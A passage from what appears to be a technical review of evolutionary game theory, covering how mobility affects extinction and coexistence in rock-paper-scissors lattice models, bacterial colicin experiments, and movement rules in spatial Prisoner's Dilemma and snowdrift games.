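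Two rough estimates put R, the distance to extinction, at 0.33 and 0.58, and their midpoint fits simulations of 100 to 500 individuals well. At that midpoint, the first strategy dies out after about 0.62N generations on average, where N is the number of individuals and a generation is the time in which each individual reacts once on average. For 1,000 individuals that is about 620 generations, far less than in a snowdrift game, where the wait grows exponentially with N.

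A second extinction soon follows. If rock dies out, nothing beats scissors, and they eliminate paper. The survivor is always the strategy that was beaten by the first to die out. With equal rates, each strategy has a one in three chance of surviving. When the rates differ, the most likely survivor is the strategy that is slowest to convert the one it beats, a result Szolnoki and colleagues call the "law of the weakest". If rock seldom breaks scissors, for example, scissors stay common and cut the paper that would have wrapped rock.

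### Spirals that grow with mobility

Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, put the three strategies on a square lattice with joined edges. Each site holds one individual or nothing, and three kinds of event take place between adjacent sites:

- **Killing.** At rate σ, an individual kills a neighbour that it beats and leaves that site empty.
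- **Reproduction.** At rate μ, an individual fills an empty neighbouring site with a copy of itself.
- **Swapping.** At rate ε, two neighbours trade places, or an individual moves into an empty neighbouring site.

Because killing and reproduction are separate events, the balanced mixture is unstable under thorough mixing. Even an infinite population swings ever closer to being all one strategy, then all the strategy that beats it. With σ = μ = 1, small deviations from balance grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 8 units of time, so the wait for extinction should grow only with the logarithm of N. (Szolnoki and colleagues give a wait proportional to N for this version too, but the 2007 paper classes extinction at high mobility as faster than that.)

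On the lattice, slow movers avoid this outcome by separating into territories. Paper's territory advances into rock's, rock's into scissors', and scissors' into paper's. Where all three meet, the boundaries rotate around the meeting point and curl into spiral arms. The patches are irregular at low swap rates, but clear spirals appear on large lattices once swaps are a few times as frequent as killing and reproduction.

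Reichenbach and colleagues measured mobility as

$$M=\frac{2\varepsilon}{N}$$

where N is now the number of sites and the side of the lattice is the unit of length. M is proportional to the share of the whole lattice that one individual explores per unit of time. They ran between 500 and 2,000 simulations on lattices from 20 × 20 to 200 × 200, starting from random arrangements, and checked whether two strategies had died out by time N. As the lattices grew, the chance of this approached zero below M = 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ and one above it, with a margin of error of 0.5 × 10⁻⁴.

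Below the threshold, the three strategies keep displacing one another and coexist for a very long time, but chance would still eventually leave only one. The average time until this happens grows faster than N, typically exponentially. Movement therefore only shortens the wait for a uniform population in this model, whereas in the 2009 Prisoner's Dilemma model it makes that outcome possible.

The swap rate at which two of the three strategies die out depends on the size of the lattice. At a swap rate of 20, M is 4 × 10⁻³ on a 100 × 100 lattice, and two strategies die out. On a 400 × 400 lattice, the same swap rate gives M = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, and all three survive. On an infinite lattice, no finite swap rate would reach the threshold.

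### Why the spirals stop fitting

The threshold follows from the speed at which territories advance, which Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey measured in *Self-Organization of Mobile Populations in Cyclic Competition* (2008). With killing and reproduction rates of 1, the argument has four steps:

1. At any one site, the three strategies take turns. A full turn lasts about 61 units of time, whatever the mobility.
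2. The boundaries move as travelling fronts. The formula 2√(sD) for a front's speed applies with s = 1/8 and D = M, which gives 0.71√M. The measured speed was about 0.63√M lattice sides per unit of time.
3. The wavelength of a spiral is the distance between one band of rock and the next. A front covers this distance in one full turn, so the wavelength is 61 × 0.63√M, or about 38√M.
4. In the simulations, spirals persisted only while their wavelength was below about 0.8 of the lattice's side. Setting 38√M equal to 0.8 gives M ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻⁴.

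The figure of 0.8 comes from simulations, so this argument explains how the threshold arises but doesn't predict its value from the rules alone. But 0.8 held at every killing and reproduction rate that Reichenbach and colleagues tried, so they could use it to predict the threshold for other rates. When reproduction is much slower than killing, for example, halving the reproduction rate halves the critical mobility.

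The square root also has a simpler explanation. M enters the equations only through the diffusion term, which contains a second derivative in space. Multiplying M by four and doubling all distances leaves that term unchanged, so the pattern is the same but twice as large. Higher mobility therefore enlarges the pattern while the system stays the same size.

The 2008 paper also found about half a spiral centre per square wavelength when the spirals grew out of random noise. Combining this with the wavelength formula shows how quickly a lattice runs out of room:

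| Mobility M | Wavelength (lattice sides) | Estimated spiral centres on the lattice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 | 34 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.21 | 11 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.81 | fewer than 1 |

In a simulation at M = 3 × 10⁻⁴, the lattice contained a single pair of spirals turning in opposite directions. This matches the estimate about as closely as such a rough estimate allows. Above the threshold, regions can no longer stay at different stages of the cycle, so the whole lattice goes through the stages together, as a well-mixed population does, and two strategies die out.

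The threshold is less certain as a swap rate than as a mobility, because the 2007 and 2008 papers convert between the two differently. The 2008 paper uses a diffusion constant of ε/(2N), a quarter of the 2007 value of M, but keeps much the same critical number and wavelength formula. On a 100 × 100 lattice, the critical swap rate is therefore about 2 by the 2007 definition and about 9 by the 2008 one. Under both definitions, it is proportional to the number of sites.

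### Bacteria on undisturbed and mixed plates

A laboratory experiment from 2002 prompted the 2006 analysis. The experimenters grew three strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* together. A producer strain released colicin, a toxin that kills the sensitive strain. A resistant strain outgrew the producer because it did not carry the toxin genes, which slowed the producer's growth. But the mutations that made the resistant strain resistant also slowed its growth, so the sensitive strain outgrew it.

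Every 24 hours, or about ten generations, the experimenters transferred a sample of each community to fresh food. They compared three treatments, with three replicates of each:

| Treatment | Daily transfer | Strains detected after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed plate | pressed once onto velvet, which carried the spatial pattern to a new plate | all three |
| Mixed plate | pressed onto the velvet four times at different angles | resistant only |
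| Shaken flask | a small sample of liquid | resistant only |

On the undisturbed plates, photographs showed the resistant strain advancing into the producer's patches and the producer advancing into those of the sensitive strain. The mixed plates are the most informative treatment because two strains disappeared even though the surface was solid, as on the undisturbed plates. The difference between liquid and solid food therefore cannot explain the loss. Other starting proportions and arrangements gave the same results.

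The experimenters stopped after about 66 generations because sensitive cells had begun to mutate into resistant ones, which the rock-paper-scissors cycle does not allow for. Coexistence on the undisturbed plates is therefore established only for that period. The strains missing from the other treatments had fallen below the level of detection but may not have gone extinct.

The main limitation for studying movement is that the experimenters did the mixing. They rearranged whole plates once a day, whereas a mobile bacterium moves gradually away from its neighbours. The results show that the three strains need a lasting spatial arrangement to coexist, but not that the bacteria's own movement would destroy it. The treatments also differed too much to reveal a threshold.

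The flask is also a poor example of extinction by pure chance, although Reichenbach and colleagues note a qualitative agreement with their 2006 model. At 0.62N generations, even 110 cells would take about as long as the whole experiment to lose their first strain, and a flask contains vastly more. The resistant strain was also the sole survivor every time. A systematic advantage fits both facts better, and the experimenters' simulation suggests one. With thorough mixing, toxin producers reached sensitive cells everywhere and quickly eliminated them, which left the resistant strain free to outgrow the producers.

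In 2007, Reichenbach and colleagues proposed a more direct test, in which bacteria would swim through soft agar and their mobility would be varied by changing the agar's concentration. For a dish 10 cm across and ten generations a day, they estimated the mobility threshold at about 500 square micrometres per second. *E. coli* can explore more than 1,000 square micrometres per second in very soft agar, and much less in firmer agar, so the experiment should be able to produce both outcomes.

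### Other shapes, ranges and starting points

That estimate for the dish borrows its threshold from a lattice with joined edges, and the way the edges join turns out to matter. Lowell (2021), in *Graph topology determines coexistence in the rock-paper-scissors system*, simulated lattices that were the same locally but closed up into different overall shapes. All three strategies survived up to a mobility of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ on the usual doughnut shape, but only up to 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ on a sphere. (Lowell defines rates and time differently from the 2007 paper, so only the ratio between these figures is meaningful here.)

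On the doughnut, the three strategies can form what Lowell calls "marching bands", parallel bands that each advance into the next all the way round, with no point where all three meet. On a sphere, a ring-shaped band would leave the other two strategies in separate caps that never touch, so the cycle could not continue. When Lowell left out the runs in which marching bands formed, the limit on the doughnut fell to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, slightly below that on the sphere. All three strategies can therefore survive in bands at mobilities too high for spirals.

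Coexistence also depends on the starting arrangement. Lowell began with one block of each strategy on an otherwise empty lattice, because this allowed coexistence at higher mobility than a random start. Szolnoki and colleagues report that spirals with several arms, which modellers can create by setting up the lattice in advance, withstand more mobility than spirals with one arm. *Basins of coexistence and extinction in spatially extended ecosystems* covers many starting mixtures and reports coexistence over a substantial part of the parameter space, on both lattices and continuous planes.

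In continuous space, strong mobility can either help or harm coexistence, depending on the radius within which individuals interact. *Cyclic competition of mobile species on continuous space* (2010) reports that the chance of coexistence passes through a minimum on the way to extinction, rather than simply falling, and that the population switches between spirals and straight waves near this minimum. The paper describes these effects as absent from lattice models, but Lowell's bands are straight waves on a lattice, so at least that pattern does not require continuous space. The dependence on radius is more important, because it means the single threshold of the 2007 model does not carry over to players on a plane.

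Movement between separate populations can even preserve the cycle. Szolnoki and colleagues describe experiments with bacteria in the intestines of mice that shared a cage. Each intestine was roughly a well-mixed population, and the strains coexisted only because bacteria could migrate between mice. Conversely, if enough permanent links connect distant sites, the shares of the three strategies can swing so widely across the whole network that only one survives, even without any movement.

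### A fourth strategy and a pair that never competes

With four strategies, high mobility can leave two survivors. Dobrinevski, Alava and colleagues (2014), in *Mobility-Dependent Selection of Competing Strategy Associations*, studied a model that amounts to rock-paper-scissors plus a fourth strategy, which beats paper and loses to scissors. Neither the fourth strategy nor rock can displace the other. Such relationships could arise among bacteria that use two different toxins.

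Every site on the lattice was full, and a winner replaced a neighbouring loser at rate 1. When the strategies started with equal shares on a 256 × 256 lattice, slow swapping eliminated the fourth strategy, and the rock-paper-scissors cycle continued. Faster swapping eliminated paper and scissors. Rock and the fourth strategy remained, and since neither could displace the other, only their positions changed after that.

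This is frozen coexistence, even though individuals keep moving. The proof that a moving population becomes uniform does not apply here, because rock and the fourth strategy can meet any number of times without either one disappearing.

Dobrinevski and colleagues explain the outcome by what happens at the border between the cycle's territory and the neutral pair's. Scissors that enter the pair's territory beat the fourth strategy but lose to rock, so the pair can either lose ground or repel them. In simulations that began with the cycle on one half of the lattice and the pair on the other, the cycle advanced when the swap rate was below about 0.05, and the pair advanced when it was higher. The exact threshold depended on the mixture of rock and the fourth strategy. The starting shares also affected which side won, and in some cases a larger initial share of the fourth strategy helped the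 cycle, which excludes that strategy.

Thorough mixing does not explain the pair's success, because a well-mixed population with equal rates drifts by chance to either the pair or the cycle. This takes a time proportional to N, and a population that reaches the cycle later loses two of those three strategies as well. On the lattice, the swap rate determined the outcome much sooner. The critical rate also depends on what happens within a few sites of a border, not on the size of the lattice. A larger lattice would therefore not protect the cycle from the pair, although it does protect three strategies from spirals that outgrow the lattice.

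## Random movement that leaves two strategies coexisting

In several models everyone moves at random by the same rule, but cooperators and defectors coexist for as long as the simulations run. Each model changes the 2009 setup by making players hop on a lattice, giving them solid bodies, slowing them down near others, or having them learn from experience instead of copying. Learning from experience can sustain a mixture indefinitely, but the other mixtures could in principle be very slow takeovers by one strategy.

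### Hopping on a lattice

Vainstein and colleagues ran their 2007 lattice model at b = 1.4. It differs from the 2009 model in three main ways: each site holds at most one player, each player has at most four neighbours, and players use copy-the-best instead of proportional imitation. In the first version, players copy before they hop, and m is again the probability of hopping when the chosen site is empty.

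With 70 per cent of the sites occupied, cooperators declined at first for every m, as they do in the 2009 model. If m was below about 0.33, they then recovered until their share levelled off and both strategies coexisted. Above that value they died out, sometimes very slowly. In this version, no density or hopping probability led to a population made up only of cooperators.

Wherever cooperators and defectors coexisted among moving players, some players were still changing strategy, so the mixture was never frozen. In a motionless population, empty sites stop waves of strategy changes from crossing the lattice, and small isolated groups keep whatever strategy they have. Even a little hopping lets these waves spread and allows defectors to reach the isolated groups.

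The payoffs at the edges of clusters help explain why both strategies persist. A cooperator on a straight, fully occupied edge has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The defector opposite earns 1.4 and copies the cooperator, so clusters of cooperators grow along straight edges. But when two clusters approach each other, a defector between them may have three cooperating neighbours and earn 4.2. No cooperator can earn more than 4, so all three switch to defection. The new defectors soon have fewer cooperators to exploit, and the clusters can grow again. *Spatial social dilemmas* describes this kind of balance on a full lattice.

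Hopping upsets the balance between cooperators and defectors because a cooperator that leaves its cluster usually becomes a defector. At a density of 0.7, a neighbouring site is empty about 30 per cent of the time, so a player with m = 0.33 moves about once in ten rounds. Even this shifts the population towards all-D. At a density of 0.9 there is less room to move, and both strategies survived at every m, including m = 1.

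### Moving before copying

The outcome can reverse if players hop after playing but before they compare payoffs. At a density of 0.7 and m = 1, the population becomes all-D if players copy and then hop, and all-C if they hop and then copy.

Suppose two neighbouring cooperators have earned 1 each, and one of them moves next to a defector who earned nothing. If players copy right after the move, the defector becomes a cooperator. If they copied before the move, they play another round before copying again. The newcomer then earns 0 while the defector earns 1.4, so the newcomer becomes a defector.

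Defectors can also carry a payoff with them. One that has just earned 1.4 from a cooperator may hop next to a lone cooperator and convert it. *Spatial social dilemmas* counted both kinds of meeting during the first 100 rounds at m = 1, and found that the balance shifts towards cooperators at a density of about 0.18:

| Density, with m = 1 and hopping before copying | Outcome |
|---|---|
| below about 0.18 | all-D |
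| about 0.18 to 0.73 | all-C |
| above about 0.73 | both strategies, with constant switching |

Two adjacent cooperators can even take over a whole population of defectors under this order of events, and they succeed more often when m is higher. (In the 2009 model at least three are necessary, because a cooperator cannot bring a payoff from elsewhere.)

Since the same lattice can produce all-C, all-D or a mixture, confining players to separate sites does not by itself preserve both strategies.

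### Other games on the same lattice

Sicardi and colleagues varied S, the payoff of a cooperator who meets a defector, while keeping T at 1.4. When players copied before hopping, the results for S = 0 held exactly for every S between −0.2 and about 0.13, because copy-the-best depends only on who earned more, not on how much more. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour earns 3 + S, and a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 2.8, so the cooperator ranks higher as long as S is above −0.2. Below that value, cooperators died out at every density and every non-zero hopping probability in the comparison. The coexistence in the 2007 model therefore extends only to a mild form of the true Prisoner's Dilemma, with S between −0.2 and 0.

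Cooperators did much better when individuals hopped before copying. With half the sites occupied, populations could become entirely or almost entirely cooperative, even at S = −2.5.

In the snowdrift game, where S is positive, more movement sometimes removed cooperators. At half occupancy and S between 0.2 and 0.4, cooperators survived at m = 0.1 but not at m = 0.5 when players copied before moving. Under the copy-the-best rule, a well-mixed population that started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors would also end up with only defectors whenever S is below 0.4, although the replicator equation predicts a stable mixture with 33 to 50 per cent cooperators for S between 0.2 and 0.4. More movement therefore seems to bring the lattice closer to the well-mixed outcome for copy-the-best.

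Sicardi and colleagues plotted averages over at least 100 runs, and such averages can suggest coexistence even when each run ends with a single strategy. Cardinot, O'Riordan and colleagues (2019), in *Mobility restores the mechanism which supports cooperation in the voluntary prisoner's dilemma*, found this in a game where players may also abstain and movement depends on payoffs. At a density of 0.1, cooperators and abstainers each averaged about half the population, but every run ended with only one of them. The evidence of coexistence is stronger for the weak Prisoner's Dilemma on a lattice, because Vainstein and colleagues also counted the players who were still switching strategies.

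### Players with solid bodies

In 2014, Vainstein and colleagues made each player a solid disc that could not overlap with others. A player whose step would cause an overlap stayed where it was. This is a cleaner test because almost everything else stayed as it was in 2009, including the plane, the copying rule and a temptation of 1.1.

In the main example, the interaction distance was about 1.87 times the typical spacing between players, so each player had roughly ten neighbours. Cooperators eventually took over when the discs filled less than about 37 per cent of the area, as they did when players were points, but both strategies remained when the discs filled more. Near the threshold, the share of cooperators levelled off at about 85 per cent.

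The 37 per cent figure applies to this interaction distance. At the shorter distances where cooperation first becomes possible, mixtures appeared once the discs filled about 25 per cent of the area.

Coexistence is measured as the average share of cooperators minus the fraction of all-C runs. This measure also works when only some runs stay mixed. If 20 runs out of 100 end all-C and the other 80 stay at 85 per cent cooperators, the average share is 0.88 and the result is 0.68. If the simulation stops too early, a run that would have become all-C later also counts as coexistence, so short runs can overstate the result.

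Coexistence in this model is trivial if the discs are wider than the interaction distance, because nobody gets close enough to play and the population stays half cooperators and half defectors. In the main example, at 37 per cent, the interaction distance is about 2.7 times the width of a disc, so players interact freely.

Vainstein and colleagues think that both strategies survive among solid players because the players block one another's way, so each stays longer in the same place with the same neighbours. This is probably part of the explanation, but slow point players also keep their neighbours for a long time and still end up all-C. Spacing may also matter. Point players sometimes crowd together by chance, so some have many more neighbours than others, and cooperators in crowded places can get unusually high total payoffs. Solid players are more evenly spaced, which may reduce that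 advantage. The simulations do not separate the two effects.

### Why defectors need a connected group

In the solid-body model, isolated groups of defectors, however large, either grew until they joined others or died out. But compact clusters of cooperators could survive on their own. Vainstein and colleagues conclude that the two strategies can coexist only if a connected group of defectors spans the whole system.

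The difference probably arises because defectors earn nothing from one another. Suppose every player has ten neighbours and b = 1.1. A lone defector among cooperators earns 11, while each of its neighbours earns 9, so defection spreads. A defector at the edge of a group of defectors might have only four cooperating neighbours and earn 4.4. A cooperator next to it with six cooperating neighbours earns 6, and the defector may copy it. The group therefore stops growing and can shrink. An isolated group may shrink until it disappears, but a group connected to others can recover when defection spreads back from them.

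At first, every population has a spanning group of defectors, because cooperators become rare in the early rounds. The outcomes diverge after about 1,000 rounds. When the discs fill less than 37 per cent of the area, the spanning group eventually breaks up and only cooperators remain.

Near the threshold, only about 15 per cent of the players are defectors. Scattered at random, they would have to make up about 40 per cent of the population to form a group that spans the square, so a spanning group this small must be stretched out between clusters of cooperators. Whether the defectors span the square therefore depends on the arrangement that results from the game as well as on their number.

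The conclusion that defectors must span the system at all times is probably too strong. In the simulations, the probability of finding a spanning group falls gradually to zero as the filled area decreases to 37 per cent, so just above the threshold many mixed populations have no spanning group at a given moment. Some may be on their way to all-C, while in others the defectors may be temporarily disconnected.

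The lattice results are consistent with the general pattern. *Spatial social dilemmas* shows cooperators and defectors coexisting at a density of 0.7, S = 0 and m = 0.1, with separate groups of cooperators within a network of defectors that spans the lattice.

### Players who slow down in company

The next model keeps players as points but makes their speed depend on how many neighbours they have. Antonioni (2015), in *Evolutionary Games in Networked Populations*, describes the simulations behind *Random Diffusion and Cooperation in Continuous Two-Dimensional Space*. A player with k neighbours moves at speed

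$$v = v_0e^{-\beta k}$$

where v₀ is the speed of a player who is alone and β measures how strongly company slows it down. If β = 0.1, a player with ten neighbours moves at 37 per cent of full speed, and one with 50 neighbours at 0.7 per cent. If β = 1, four neighbours are enough to reduce the speed to 2 per cent. The rule is the same for cooperators and defectors, and directions are still random.

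Antonioni simulated a weak Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 1.3, v₀ = 0.01 and the copy-the-best rule. When all players moved at a constant speed, this game led to full cooperation. With β = 0.1, players gathered into dense clusters, some all cooperators and others all defectors, and 57 per cent of players were cooperating after 2,000 rounds. With β = 1, the clusters were looser and more elongated, and 38 per cent cooperated. Each percentage comes from a single run, so the difference may be due to chance.

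The coexistence is nearly frozen because the clusters are out of range of one another. The few players still wandering between clusters rarely change anything. A defector who reaches the edge of a dense cluster of cooperators usually earns much less than they do and copies them. A lone cooperator who reaches a group of defectors earns nothing and switches to defecting.

The division also reinforces itself, because players slow down further as they gain neighbours. With β = 0.1, a player who keeps 50 neighbours needs about 22,000 times as long to drift a given distance as a player who is alone. Players are points with no size, so clusters can keep getting denser, and the average number of neighbours kept rising in runs of 20,000 rounds. Moving players can also keep their partners by aligning their directions in flocks, and *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma Game in Flocks* (2009) likewise reports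 that different strategies coexist.

At constant speed, whether movement helps cooperation depends on the copying rule. Movement made little difference under proportional imitation, but under copy-the-best it led to full cooperation in the stag hunt, raised cooperation in the snowdrift game, and made cooperation possible in a large part of the Prisoner's Dilemma range. The results were similar with an average of four or eight neighbours. Antonioni attributes the gain to small clusters of cooperators that form by chance and grow as other cooperators wander in and nearby defectors copy the clusters' high-earning members.

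### Learning instead of copying

Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025), in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the partly empty 100×100 lattice but replaced the copying rule with Q-learning. Each player keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of how much each available action is worth, and normally takes the action with the highest one. It keeps separate estimates for rounds that follow cooperation and rounds that follow defection. After earning a payoff π, it updates the estimate Q for the action it took:

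$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)Q + \alpha(\pi + \gamma Q_{\max})$$

Here $Q_{\max}$ is the best estimate available for the next round, α = 0.75 is the learning rate, and γ = 0.8 is the weight on future payoffs.

In the first version with movement, a player could cooperate, defect or try to hop to a random empty site next to it. Mangold and colleagues ran this version ten times for each setting, with 20,000 steps per run. At b = 1.4, cooperation and defection both persisted at all the densities and hopping rates compared, and mobility made little difference to the level of cooperation.

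The players also explored by ignoring their estimates 2 per cent of the time and choosing an action at random. One in three of these random choices is to cooperate. Each step has 10,000 actions, so about 67 of them would be cooperation even if every player had learned to defect. Similarly, a few players would defect in a population that had learned to cooperate. Neither all-C nor all-D is an absorbing state, because exploration, like mutation in biological models, can always bring back a strategy that nobody is using.

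Exploration alone would produce only a few cooperators, but learning can also bring players back to cooperation. Suppose a player's highest estimate, Q, is for defecting, but all its neighbours defect too, so it earns nothing. Its new estimate is 0.25Q + 0.75 × 0.8Q = 0.85Q. After 20 such rounds, the estimate has fallen to about 4 per cent of its original value, and cooperating may look better. This fits Mangold and colleagues' explanation that players learn that nobody earns anything when everyone defects.

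They also tested versions in which players could not choose a strategy directly:

| Actions available | Can players revive a lost strategy? | Result at b = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, defect, move | yes | both strategies persist |
| Copy the best neighbour, move | no | cooperation vanishes at nearly all settings |
| Copy the best neighbour, stay unchanged, move | no | slow players sustain cooperation at more densities |

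In the last two versions, players explored 15 per cent of the time, much more than in the first, but exploring only meant choosing at random whether to copy, move or stay unchanged. All-C and all-D were absorbing states again. Exploration therefore protects a mixture only if it lets players try a different strategy.

Some cooperators survived without that option, mainly when players moved slowly and the density was near the percolation threshold of 0.59. In one example, with a hopping rate of 0.01, clusters of cooperators were still resisting defectors after 100,000 steps. Players who chose to stay unchanged made such clusters sturdier by shielding those who copied. These versions are less comparable with the 2009 model, where cooperators and defectors moved alike, because defectors learned to move more often.

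### True coexistence or a slow takeover

Both strategies can persist forever only in the version with a free choice between cooperation and defection. In the others, a strategy that disappears cannot return, so a finite population stays mixed only until one strategy dies out by chance.

Under the 2009 copying rule, one strategy must eventually take over a population of solid players if the discs have room to change places, as they should when they fill only 37 per cent of the area. The probability that a defector copies a cooperator is always below 1/b, or about 0.91 at b = 1.1, so there is always some chance that no defector switches for as long as necessary. Meanwhile, movement can put a cooperator next to a defector who earns more. (If the cooperator earns more at first, it has more cooperating neighbours, which the defector would gain if the two swapped places.) The cooperator may then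 defect, and the same can happen to every other cooperator, so any mixture can end in all-D.

That argument fails on the lattice, because under copy-the-best a defector must switch whenever a nearby cooperator has earned the most. The population could still become uniform in other ways. At a density of 0.7 and b = 1.4, for example, all the players could by chance form a solid band, with cooperators on one side and defectors on the other. The cooperators at the boundary would earn 3 and the defectors 1.4, so cooperation could advance one row per round until no defectors were left. None of the lattice papers proves that every mixture can reach such an arrangement, so permanent coexistence on the lattice remains possible in theory.

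The simulations give some idea of how long the mixtures last:

| Model | Largest scale reported | Can a finite population become uniform? |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice hopping with copy-the-best | 500×500 sites; over 10 million rounds in some cases | yes from some mixtures; unproven for all |
| Solid bodies | 16,384 players | yes, if bodies can change places |
| Slowing down in company | 20,000 rounds | probably, but clusters hardly move |
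| Learning with a free choice of strategy | 100×100 sites; 20,000 steps | only briefly |

Sicardi and colleagues report that their lattice populations usually settled within 1,000 rounds, though some had not settled after 10 million. Much more happens in each of these rounds than in a round of the 2009 model, because lattice players copy with certainty and can move a full site. The 1,000 rounds are therefore not directly comparable with that model's longer plateaus, which ended in sudden takeovers. The share of players who keep switching also stays steady, which suggests that the strategies are in balance rather than that one is taking over.

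A chance takeover is less likely on a large lattice because a strategy has to disappear everywhere at once. Suppose a 100×100 lattice behaves like 25 separate regions, each with an even chance of being free of defectors at a given moment. The probability that all 25 are free of them at once is about 1 in 34 million. A 500×500 lattice would have 625 such regions, and the probability would fall to about 1 in 10<sup>188</sup>. Real regions are not independent, but if defectors survive in roughly this way, the wait for a takeover grows exponentially with the lattice's area, as it does with population size in a well-mixed snowdrift game.

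The solid-body simulations offer some support for this. When the discs filled about 28 per cent of the area, larger populations became all-C over a narrower range of interaction distances, as expected if small populations sometimes lose their last defectors by chance. But the range eventually stopped narrowing as the population grew, so all-C is not just a small-population effect. A direct test would measure the average time to fixation at several population sizes, which none of these papers reports.

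The exact range of coexistence is less certain than the fact that it occurs. On the lattice, the time cooperators take to die out seems to grow without limit as m approaches 0.33 from above. In the solid-body model, the time defectors take to die out grows in the same way as the filled area approaches 37 per cent from below. A population close to either limit can look mixed only because the simulation was too short, so longer runs could shift both limits and narrow the range of coexistence.

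## Movement that depends on strategy or payoff

When everyone moves by the same random rule, movement tends to mix the two strategies. If cooperators and defectors move at different speeds, or choose where to go, movement can also sort them, so that cooperators meet one another more often than by chance. Movement that depends on payoff can violate a premise of the proof for the 2009 model, because a player who stays wherever its payoff is high may never meet the players who could convert it.

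### Defectors that move faster

Fast defectors sound like bad news for cooperators, but they can help cooperators in models where the population grows and shrinks with its payoffs.

*Pattern Formation in Agent-Based and PDE Models for Evolutionary Games* (Yao, Xu and Cooney, 2025) studies the hawk-dove game, also called the snowdrift game, in which hawks defect and doves cooperate. Two doves earn 2 each, two hawks lose 1 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 4 and the dove earns 0. The simulated population lives in a row of 100 patches, and everyone in a patch plays everyone else there. Higher payoffs lead to more births, and crowding causes deaths. Without movement, each patch settles at about 444 hawks and 222 doves.

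Suppose a patch has x more hawks and y more doves than this. For small x and y, the equations behind the model give

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\frac{14}{9}x+\frac{16}{9}y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-\frac{4}{9}x+\frac{2}{9}y$$

The last term is positive, so extra doves lead to still more doves, because doves do well near other doves. Hawks normally stop this growth by multiplying where doves are common (the 16/9 term) and then reducing the doves' numbers (the −4/9 term). But if hawks move much faster than doves, the extra hawks leave before they can build up. The doves keep increasing where they are, while the departing hawks hold down the doves nearby. A uniform population then breaks up into crowded and sparse regions. This is called a Turing instability, after Alan Turing, who proposed the mechanism to explain patterns in living things.

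The speed difference has to be large. If ρ is the hawks' diffusion constant divided by the doves', the uniform mixture is unstable when

$$\frac{2}{9}\rho-\frac{14}{9}>\frac{4}{3}\sqrt{\rho}$$

which simplifies to ρ > 49. On the finite interval that Yao and colleagues analysed, only certain wavelengths fit, which raises the threshold slightly to 49.2. Patterns appeared in their simulations of individual hawks and doves at a ratio of about 50.

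The instability only partly separates hawks from doves. Both are most numerous in the same places, but doves are more concentrated there. Both strategies end up with larger populations and higher average payoffs than in the uniform mixture.

Roy, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-induced instabilities promote cooperation in eco-evolutionary networks*, found a similar effect in an ecological public goods game, in which group size depends on population size. With the multiplication factor of 4 that they used, a cooperator in a group of fewer than four gets back more than it contributes, so cooperators gain when the population is sparse. As the population grows, groups become larger and defectors gain. In a single well-mixed population, the two strategies settle into a stable mixture with about five defectors per cooperator.

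They then placed such a population at each of 1,000 nodes of a network and let individuals move along its links. Nodes had ten links on average, but a few had many more. The uniform mixture became unstable once defectors diffused about 17.55 times as fast as cooperators. When defectors diffused 100 times as fast, cooperators outnumbered them at about 35 per cent of the nodes, and the pattern stopped changing after about 1,000 units of time. Cooperators rose from 16 to 38 per cent of the whole population, and total density more than doubled.

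Nodes with more links were more likely to have a majority of cooperators. The best-connected fifth of nodes had cooperative majorities more than twice as often as the least-connected fifth, but the correlation between a node's number of links and having a cooperative majority was only about 0.17. Roy and colleagues explain the weak correlation by showing that a node with a moderate number of links can settle into either of two stable states, depending on its initial state.

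The state of the whole network also depends on its history. When the ratio rose gradually from a low value, patches appeared only near 17.55. Once formed, they remained when the ratio fell to 11 and then to 8.6. Two populations with identical rules can therefore differ permanently, one uniform and the other patchy.

In both models, the two strategies would coexist even in a well-mixed population, so unequal speeds change their arrangement and numbers but are not the reason both survive. In harsher conditions, unequal speeds can determine whether the population survives at all. *Directed migration shapes cooperation in spatial ecological public goods games* (Funk and Hauert, 2019) describes public goods games in which a well-mixed population dies out, but faster defectors allow both strategies to survive in patches. If cooperators move faster instead, the patches disappear and the population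 dies out.

In the 2009 model, the losing strategy would still disappear eventually if the two strategies moved at different speeds, because the proof that populations become uniform holds as long as both speeds are above zero. The model also has no births to rebuild a strategy's numbers when it becomes rare.

### Pursuit and escape

Funk and Hauert tested whether cooperators benefit from running away from defectors by adding four tendencies, one at a time, to otherwise random movement. They focused on conditions in which the population needs the public good to survive.

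| Tendency | Effect |
|---|---|
| Cooperators move towards cooperators | patches form, but strong attraction can stop the population from expanding |
| Defectors move away from defectors | patches form and the population is more likely to survive |
| Defectors move towards cooperators | densities even out and extinction becomes more likely |
| Cooperators move away from defectors | densities even out and extinction becomes more likely |

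Fleeing from defectors fails because cooperators benefit one another only when they are close together. Cooperators that scatter into empty space produce too little of the public good, and defectors soon reach them anyway.

Cooperators can also escape as a group. In *Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki (2013) let movement evolve. Any number of individuals can occupy a lattice site, and each plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with the others there. Offspring inherit a strategy, a migration rate and preferences for moving up, down, left or right, all of which can mutate. Individuals don't sense where defectors are or whether the next site is better.

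Defectors repeatedly chased cooperators across the lattice. In one run, a cluster of cooperators appeared in generation 931 and spread downwards as it grew. By generation 976, defectors had emerged in its centre, and by generation 997 they had exploited nearly all of it. By then another cluster had formed at the top of the lattice. It also moved down, and defectors overran it by generation 1,062. In another run the chase went to the right. Defectors probably keep up because they descend from the cooperators they exploit and so inherit the cluster's direction.

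Over a thousand runs per setting, populations whose directions of movement could evolve died out less often than those whose members all moved at random or all moved the same way. Cooperation survived in the population as a whole even though no single cluster lasted.

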